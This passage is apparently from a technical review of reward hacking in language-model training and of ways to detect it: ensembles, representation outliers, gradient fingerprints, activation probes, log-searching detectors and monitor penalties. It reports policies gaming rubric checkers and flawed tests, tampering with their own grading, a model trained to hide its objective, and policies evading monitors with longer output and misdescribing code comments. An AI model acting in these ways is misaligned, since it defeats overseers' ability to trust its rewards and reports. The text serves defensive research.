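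A rising exploitation rate doesn't necessarily mean the policy is making more false claims. A checker's verdicts fluctuate, so some credits disappear at one checkpoint and count as new at the next. Once real improvements run out, these fluctuations make up a larger share of the new credits. The decline on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, is harder to explain this way. With the weak checker, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, although their published scores give about 19%. With the strong checker, the score was still 0.316 at step 450, close to its peak of 0.319.

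The researchers also sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0%, the checker credited a response that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the response had stated it, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak checker gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of causes was almost the same for both.

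The strong checker also cut the loss of overall quality by more than half, according to judges who didn't see the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the decline shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some decline remained, which fits the earlier diagnosis that the rubrics left out important failings. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including certain content, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content.

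### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric $C_i$ for question $x_i$ into the policy's prompt and generated ten responses $o_{ij}$. With $\ell$ as a response's average log-probability per token, the gap is

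$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\big[\ell_t(o_{ij}\mid x_i) - \ell_t(o_{ij}\mid x_i, C_i)\big],$$

where $|D| = 300$ is the number of questions and $K = 10$ the number of responses to each. The gap is normally negative, and it closes as it approaches zero. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric.

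Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the positions of their peaks are more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. The training reward always peaked at or near the end, so with the weak checker it could not be used to decide when to stop. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak was slightly better than stopping at the training reward's peak, with a loss of at most 0.13% in panel reward compared with 0.45% to 1.81%.

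The panel's scores for the responses written with the rubric stayed high and stable, so a decline in their quality doesn't explain why the gap closed. Length doesn't explain it either, since responses grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The signal can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover. With the strong checker, the gap continued to close until the last checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have seen steady progress, but judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training. Each configuration also had only one training run, so it isn't clear how reliably the peaks would coincide in other runs.

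### How many trusted labels a check needs

When people supply the trusted score, the main cost is their time. Suppose a policy's true success rate falls from $p_1 = 60\%$ to $p_2 = 50\%$ between two checkpoints. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. In a standard two-sided test, the number of labels needed at each checkpoint is approximately

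$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390 answers. If a medical expert needs ten minutes per answer, one checkpoint takes 65 hours.

Smaller falls take many more labels to detect. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% requires about 1,530 labels per checkpoint, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Checking twenty checkpoints with 390 labels each requires 7,800 labels, more than the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues used to train the reward model for most of their Atari games. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would also have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% between the tests keeps that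 chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of labels needed per checkpoint from 390 to about 730.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can reduce the number needed. If 15% of prompts change from success to failure and 5% change the other way, about 155 prompts are enough, because prompts with unchanged outcomes no longer add noise. This reduction disappears if the outcomes at the two checkpoints are unrelated.

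The average success rate is also a poor way to find a rare exploit. If 1% of responses contain one, the average will hardly change, and a developer has to inspect about 300 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Inspecting the responses with the highest internal reward should find such cases sooner, because training reinforces those responses. The developer can't estimate the overall success rate from this sample, so they would need some random responses as well.

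### When the trusted measure makes the same mistakes

These calculations assume the trusted labels are right. Suppose true success falls from 60% to 40%, but the trusted measure shares most of the proxy's errors and passes three quarters of the new failures. Measured success then falls only to 55%. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 1,530 labels per checkpoint, compared with about 95 for the true fall. If the measure passes all the new failures, no number of labels will reveal them. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update came close to this last case, because users' ratings influenced both the reward and the test.

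Mahmoud and colleagues chose panel members from three different companies, which makes shared errors less likely but can't exclude them. They compared the models with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 judgements in each field, using a score that averages accuracy on passes and failures (macro-F1, out of 100). The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak checker scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports the finding that it was worse. But the strong checker scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. The expert comparison therefore gives little reason to assume the panel is right when it rejects a credit from the strong checker, and some of the 15% to 28% may reflect the panel's own mistakes.

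Asking the trusted judges a different question can reveal errors that better judges would miss if asked the original one. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models made both comparisons, so the difference came from the rubric rather than their ability. Both comparisons would still miss a flaw that these models don't notice with or without the rubric.

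A trusted measure can also be accurate but too coarse. *CriticHack* (2026) reports on robots trained with a learned reward that scored images of their attempts. The reward model could tell successes from failures, and the robots' success rate rose during training, but they also handled the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low, while attempts with the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher. Training therefore turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-object failures. In a hypothetical example, successes might rise from 30 to 55 per hundred attempts while wrong-object failures rise from 5 to 20. The success rate would be correct, but only a separate count of each kind of failure would show the harm. *CriticHack* recommends checking how the reward model scores the policy's own failures before optimization begins,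 because those scores predicted which failures would become more common.

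## Detecting the failure without a trusted measure

A developer without a gold reward can't see the true score fall, but exploitation may leave other signs. Reward models trained on the same data may start to disagree, or the policy's responses may produce unusual activations inside the reward model. The policy may also come to represent what its evaluator accepts, which the self-internalization gap is meant to measure. Testing these signals still requires trusted labels, so researchers test them in settings where they have those labels and hide them from the detector.

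### Disagreement among several reward models

An undertrained reward model's training data doesn't settle how it should score unfamiliar responses. If a developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, their scores for such responses may differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using groups of five models, called ensembles. The models in each group differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data.

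The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Coste and colleagues compared this with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

$r_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar r$ is the average of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The table applies the three rules to made-up scores, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

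| Response | Five scores | Average | Variance | Lowest | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 5.76 | 1.0 | −0.68 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 4.8 | 4.99 |

The average ranks the second response above the good one, but both cautious rules rank the good one higher. The penalty roughly corrects for overconfidence by lowering scores that the data leaves uncertain. None of the rules helps with the third response, where the models agree but are wrong.

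Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues and mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in some runs to imitate disagreement among human judges. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules also helped at every dataset size tested, so an ensemble adds to the benefit of more data.

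Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, of weight 0.01. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimization, which greatly reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

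Disagreement among the reward models can also be a warning sign. When the policy was trained on the five models' average score with noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold. With clean labels, the variance started much lower and nearly tripled. Because the starting level depends on the labels, a developer would do better to watch for growth than to set a fixed threshold.

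Measuring disagreement between reward models from their raw scores can mislead, because comparison data determine only the difference between two responses' scores. If one model scores a pair 102 and 101 and another scores it 2 and 1, both give the same one-point difference, yet the variance for each response is 2,500. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

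### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and turned each one into five reward models. At each size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But two reward models built on different language models gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for an assistant's replies.

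Reward models built on the same language model were more alike, and each tended to overrate the outputs that the others scored highest. An ensemble of such models takes little compute to build, and Coste and colleagues used this kind. In the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble built on one language model did, and 90% when an ensemble built on five did. Most developers can't train five language models from scratch, and at the largest scale probably none can.

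Even the more varied ensembles had blind spots. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that policies picked up from every member:

- The assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether judges had preferred them or not, but after training the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post.
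- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that an ensemble measures uncertainty well for responses near the ones it learned to tell apart, but underestimates it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the terms used here, disagreement is evidence of an undertrained reward but is little help in detecting a misspecified one, since models trained on the same misleading labels will be wrong in the same way. The lists suggest that disagreement can miss some undertraining too. They were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them.

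Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their output layer or in a small set of added parameters (a low-rank adapter), and it reports that the adapters work better against reward hacking. Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the adapter and averaging methods apply only to reward models that started from the same language model, so shared errors remain a concern. A merged model also gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to monitor.

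### Outliers inside the reward model

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the response into a list of numbers, its internal representation. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained reward models to keep this representation as small as possible, then looked for responses that landed far from the usual ones. The training objective is

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the pair of responses, $S$ the representation and $Y$ the judge's preference. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping whatever predicts the preference, and the second charges it for anything else it keeps. Neither term can be calculated directly. In practice the encoder produces a normal distribution for each response, and training adds to the usual Bradley–Terry penalty the KL divergence between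 that distribution and a standard normal one.

In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, an ordinary reward model led to overoptimization late in training, while the gold reward kept rising with InfoRM. Miao and colleagues also noticed that overoptimization coincided with many outliers in InfoRM's compressed representation, and they proposed an index of how far the policy's responses had moved from the starting policy's.

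A 2025 extension, by Miao, Ding and colleagues in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turns this into a statistical test. It begins with responses from the starting policy and calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their representations. For a new response with representation $s$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu).$$

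The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far a response lies from the mean of the starting policy's responses, relative to their usual spread in each direction. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response one unit from the mean along the first dimension has $D^2 = 1$, while a response one unit away along the second has $D^2 = 100$. If the starting responses follow a normal distribution, the chance of a distance at least this large is $e^{-D^2/2}$ in two dimensions, which is 61% for the first response and practically zero for the second. The method flags a response when this chance is below 1%, which here means $D^2 > 9.21$, and reports the share of flagged responses. The starting policy itself would produce a share of about 1%.

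Miao, Ding and colleagues report that hacked responses stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets, while normal responses from trained policies stayed close to those from the starting policies. This result depends on GPT-4's judgement of which responses were hacked. The researchers suggest using the share of flagged responses to choose training settings and to stop a run early. They also use the distance as a penalty during training.

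The outliers didn't appear in reward models trained without the compression, so a developer with an ordinary reward model would have to train a new one before using the test. The compression also won't necessarily remove a bias toward length. If longer answers usually won the training comparisons, length helps predict the preference, so the first term of the objective favors keeping it whether or not longer answers are better. Distance only measures how unusual a response is, so a policy that flatters a little more often, in ways the starting policy already did, could raise its reward without producing many outliers.

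### Fingerprints in the policy's gradients

Some hacks leave no visible mark in the text. A model may copy an answer that leaked into its prompt, then write a plausible solution that ends with it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at the gradient instead, which gives the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make the response more probable. The idea is that honest solutions and shortcuts depend on different computations and so pull the parameters in different directions. The procedure, published in April 2026, has four steps:

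1. Choose the five layers in which the model's internal representation changes most, add a small adapter to each, and calculate the gradient of the response for the adapters alone.
2. Compress the gradient with a fixed random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints of many responses into two clusters.
4. Read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and decide which cluster consists of hacks.

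Any other response gets a score between 0 and 1 from its squared distances to the two centres. If the squared distances are 0.5 to the hacking centre and 1.5 to the honest one, the score is $1/(1+e^{0.5-1.5}) \approx 0.73$, which makes a hack more likely than not. In the experiments, strong language models did the reading in step 4.

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested detection on three tasks. In the mathematics and programming tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint to the answer. They replaced the hint with a wrong one and counted a response as honest if it stayed correct. The third task was multiple-choice logic, where a model can earn the reward by guessing, and GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer. The researchers scored each detection method by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hacks with the share of hacks that the method flagged. The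 fingerprints reached about 80% on logic and programming. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the answer reached about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning reached 40% on logic and 10% on programming.

Detection got worse once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. Wang, Pham and colleagues consider this late stage less important, since a developer would want to step in earlier. The same tendency could also cause trouble at the start, when there may be no hacks to separate. Only the reading in step 4 would reveal that.

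None of the three tasks used a learned reward. The hack in each was a shortcut to an answer that a program would accept, and the written reasoning could look the same whether or not the model took the shortcut. Exploiting a reward model usually changes the text itself, for example by making it longer or more flattering. It isn't known whether gradients would separate such responses from good ones, or would reveal anything that reading the responses wouldn't.

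### Planting a bias and searching the logs for it

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) builds a setting closer to a learned reward. A language model scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains one planted feature, such as self-praise. The policy receives only the total. Because the researchers can see the two parts separately, they know when the policy starts to collect the bonus.

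They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with four biases for each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature that the bias rewarded was probably too rare for the policy to find in time. Training without a planted bias raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

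Wang, Hao and colleagues marked the start of hacking at the first training step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature both exceeded their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Planted bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
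| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| Instructions | Output format | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that it was less common in successful ones. Policies found the biases with higher ratios sooner, presumably because training on the real task made good responses more common, and those features along with them. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six runs with one small policy. If it holds, the earliest exploits also look the most like real progress.

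The detector in the last column is a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training log. It is given the step number, prompt, response, total score and rubric, but not the separate scores. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs, and narrows down when it became common. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking became common were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format bias, which spread slowly. General-purpose coding agents also found the hacking, but their estimates of the timing were less accurate.

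Two simpler monitors, which read the responses step by step without comparing early and late ones, missed three of the six runs. Letting one of them see the score didn't help. Self-praise in a single response can look harmless, and it becomes suspicious only when nearly every response contains it.

The comparison covers only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. Each run also had a single bias with a clear yes-or-no test and a fixed bonus. A real judge has many weaker biases at once, and Wang, Hao and colleagues leave combinations to future work. The approach has a practical advantage over the others because it needs only the training log.

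### What the policy knows about its evaluator

In a study published in June 2026, Beigi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that precedes reward hacking. Their evaluator was an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes, not a learned reward, and their policy learned to pass it while failing the full tests.

The warning sign is called PRIME, short for proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation. Its three components are correctness self-assessment (judging whether a solution solves the task), proxy recognition (predicting what the tests will accept) and exploit reasoning (finding a way to pass without solving the task).

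To measure the components, Beigi and colleagues showed every checkpoint of the policy the same programs and asked it one question about each component. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The direct questions uncovered more exploit reasoning than the policy wrote down while working on the tasks, and about a third of what they uncovered never appeared in that written reasoning.

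The researchers also looked for the components in the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each component, they averaged the activations recorded before high-graded answers, subtracted the average for low-graded ones, and used the difference as a direction:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

An activation $h$ that points further along $v$ gets a higher score. On held-out examples, these scores ranked a high-graded case above another case 85% to 90% of the time, depending on the component.

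| Sign | Step, by direct questions | Step, by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 27 | 22 |
| Proxy recognition | 47 | 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | 96 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 (observed in the policy's programs) | |

The activations seem to give the earliest warning, but Beigi and colleagues calculated the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common. A developer midway through a first run wouldn't have them yet. Directions from an earlier run might work, but the researchers didn't test this.

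The policy's answers to the direct questions also predicted how much hacking would follow. The researchers calculated the share of a fixed set of known hacks for which these answers scored at least 4 on all three components. This share passed 0.35 at around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. It helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high share were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low share reached only 25%.

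The signal measures what the policy can do, which may differ from what it does. When Beigi and colleagues switched a policy that was already hacking to the full tests, its hacking rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03 in 80 steps, but the PRIME share stayed near 0.73. A developer relying on that share would have missed the improvement. The share was still partly informative, because hacking came back within 22 steps of returning to the flawed tests, compared with 164 the first time.

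Removing the three directions from the policy's activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed ordinary programming accuracy, which fell from 0.61 to 0.59. This supports the view that the policy uses the knowledge when it hacks. However, the removal also caused more ordinary failures on the tested tasks, which limits its use as a fix.

The method needs trusted labels only to build the set of known hacks, which are programs that pass the proxy tests and fail the full ones. With a learned reward, an expert would need to collect some responses that the reward model overrates, but could do this once instead of at every checkpoint. A larger problem is that the policy may have no information about the reward model's errors for questions to reveal. A model can reason about what a test suite leaves out, but the agent that walked in loops on the grid had no information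 about the error in its reward network. Policies that drift into long or list-shaped answers may be closer to that agent.

### Auditing a model that pleases reward models

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could discover a model's hidden objective without being told what to look for. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models overrate. They trained it first on synthetic documents describing supposed biases of reward models, then on examples that exploited some of those biases. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, and further training taught it not to admit its objective.

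Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, analysing the model's internal features and testing it with unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it didn't find the objective.

Only one team worked in the restricted condition, so skill or luck could account for part of the difference. The training data was also unusually revealing because it included documents that openly discussed the biases. When a policy picks up a bias from an actual reward model, no such documents describe it. The developer still has the log of responses and rewards, which is what the automated detector searched in the planted-bias experiments.

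### Training against the detector

A working detector can also be built into the reward, and an experiment from December 2025 compared two ways of doing so. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems with a loophole that let it interfere with its own grading. It used the loophole in 0.09% of its answers before training and in 79% after 200 steps with no safeguard.

The first safeguard, a penalty, subtracted the value of a correct answer from the reward for any response that a monitor flagged. The second, screening, left flagged responses out of the update. Each combination of safeguard and monitor had three runs.

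With a monitor that was always right, both safeguards worked. The hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both policies solved more problems than a policy trained without the loophole. Some hacking remained with screening because it removed only successful hacks. Correct answers that also tampered with the grading were still rewarded, so the tendency to tamper grew.

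With less accurate monitors, penalties generally suppressed hacking better than screening did, but they harmed programming ability more because they mistakenly punished honest answers. Accuracy alone didn't determine how well a monitor prevented hacking. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the policy's activations, was right about 80% of the time during training, and hacking stayed at 0% when its flags triggered the penalty. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking averaged 15% because it took hold in one of the three runs. A language model judge was right only about half the time, but penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection because it caught most of the hacks. When it was used for screening, two of the three runs ended in hacking.

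The run that escaped the 90% monitor shows how a penalty can be too small. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, and an answer that passed earned another 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty is 3, a hack earns

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

on average, still more than an honest failure. On problems that the policy can't solve, hacking therefore remains its best option. If the monitor never flags honest answers, the penalty has to exceed $3/q$ to remove this incentive, where $q$ is the share of hacks caught. That is 3.33 for a monitor that catches 90% and 4.29 for one that catches 70%.

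A policy can also learn to produce hacks that the monitor misses. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training. In one run, the responses grew unusually long, and the language model judge was less accurate on long responses. In another, the policy added more comments to its code, some of which misdescribed the code. There were too few of these runs to establish that the policies had adapted to the monitors, but one would expect adaptation, since a reward with a penalty attached is still a proxy. Training will favour any response that scores well because the monitor is wrong about it.

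A one-off filter gives the policy less opportunity to adapt. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped a run before hacking took over, collected responses with correct final answers, removed those with suspicious fingerprints and trained the policy to imitate the rest. True accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% when they chose responses at random. Continuing the original training would have lowered it to 5.7%, and training without hints reached 48.4%. On programming problems, filtering by fingerprint raised accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%.

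Using a detector in training also makes its readings harder to interpret. When Coste and colleagues penalised disagreement among their reward models, the variance with noisy labels grew by only about 20%, compared with 2.5-fold without the penalty. The policy may have stopped exploiting the reward models' errors or moved to errors that all five shared, and the variance would look much the same in both cases. Coste and colleagues could confirm with a gold reward that the policy had improved. A developer without one could monitor with a second detector that is kept out of training, but this helps only if it catches hacks that the first misses.
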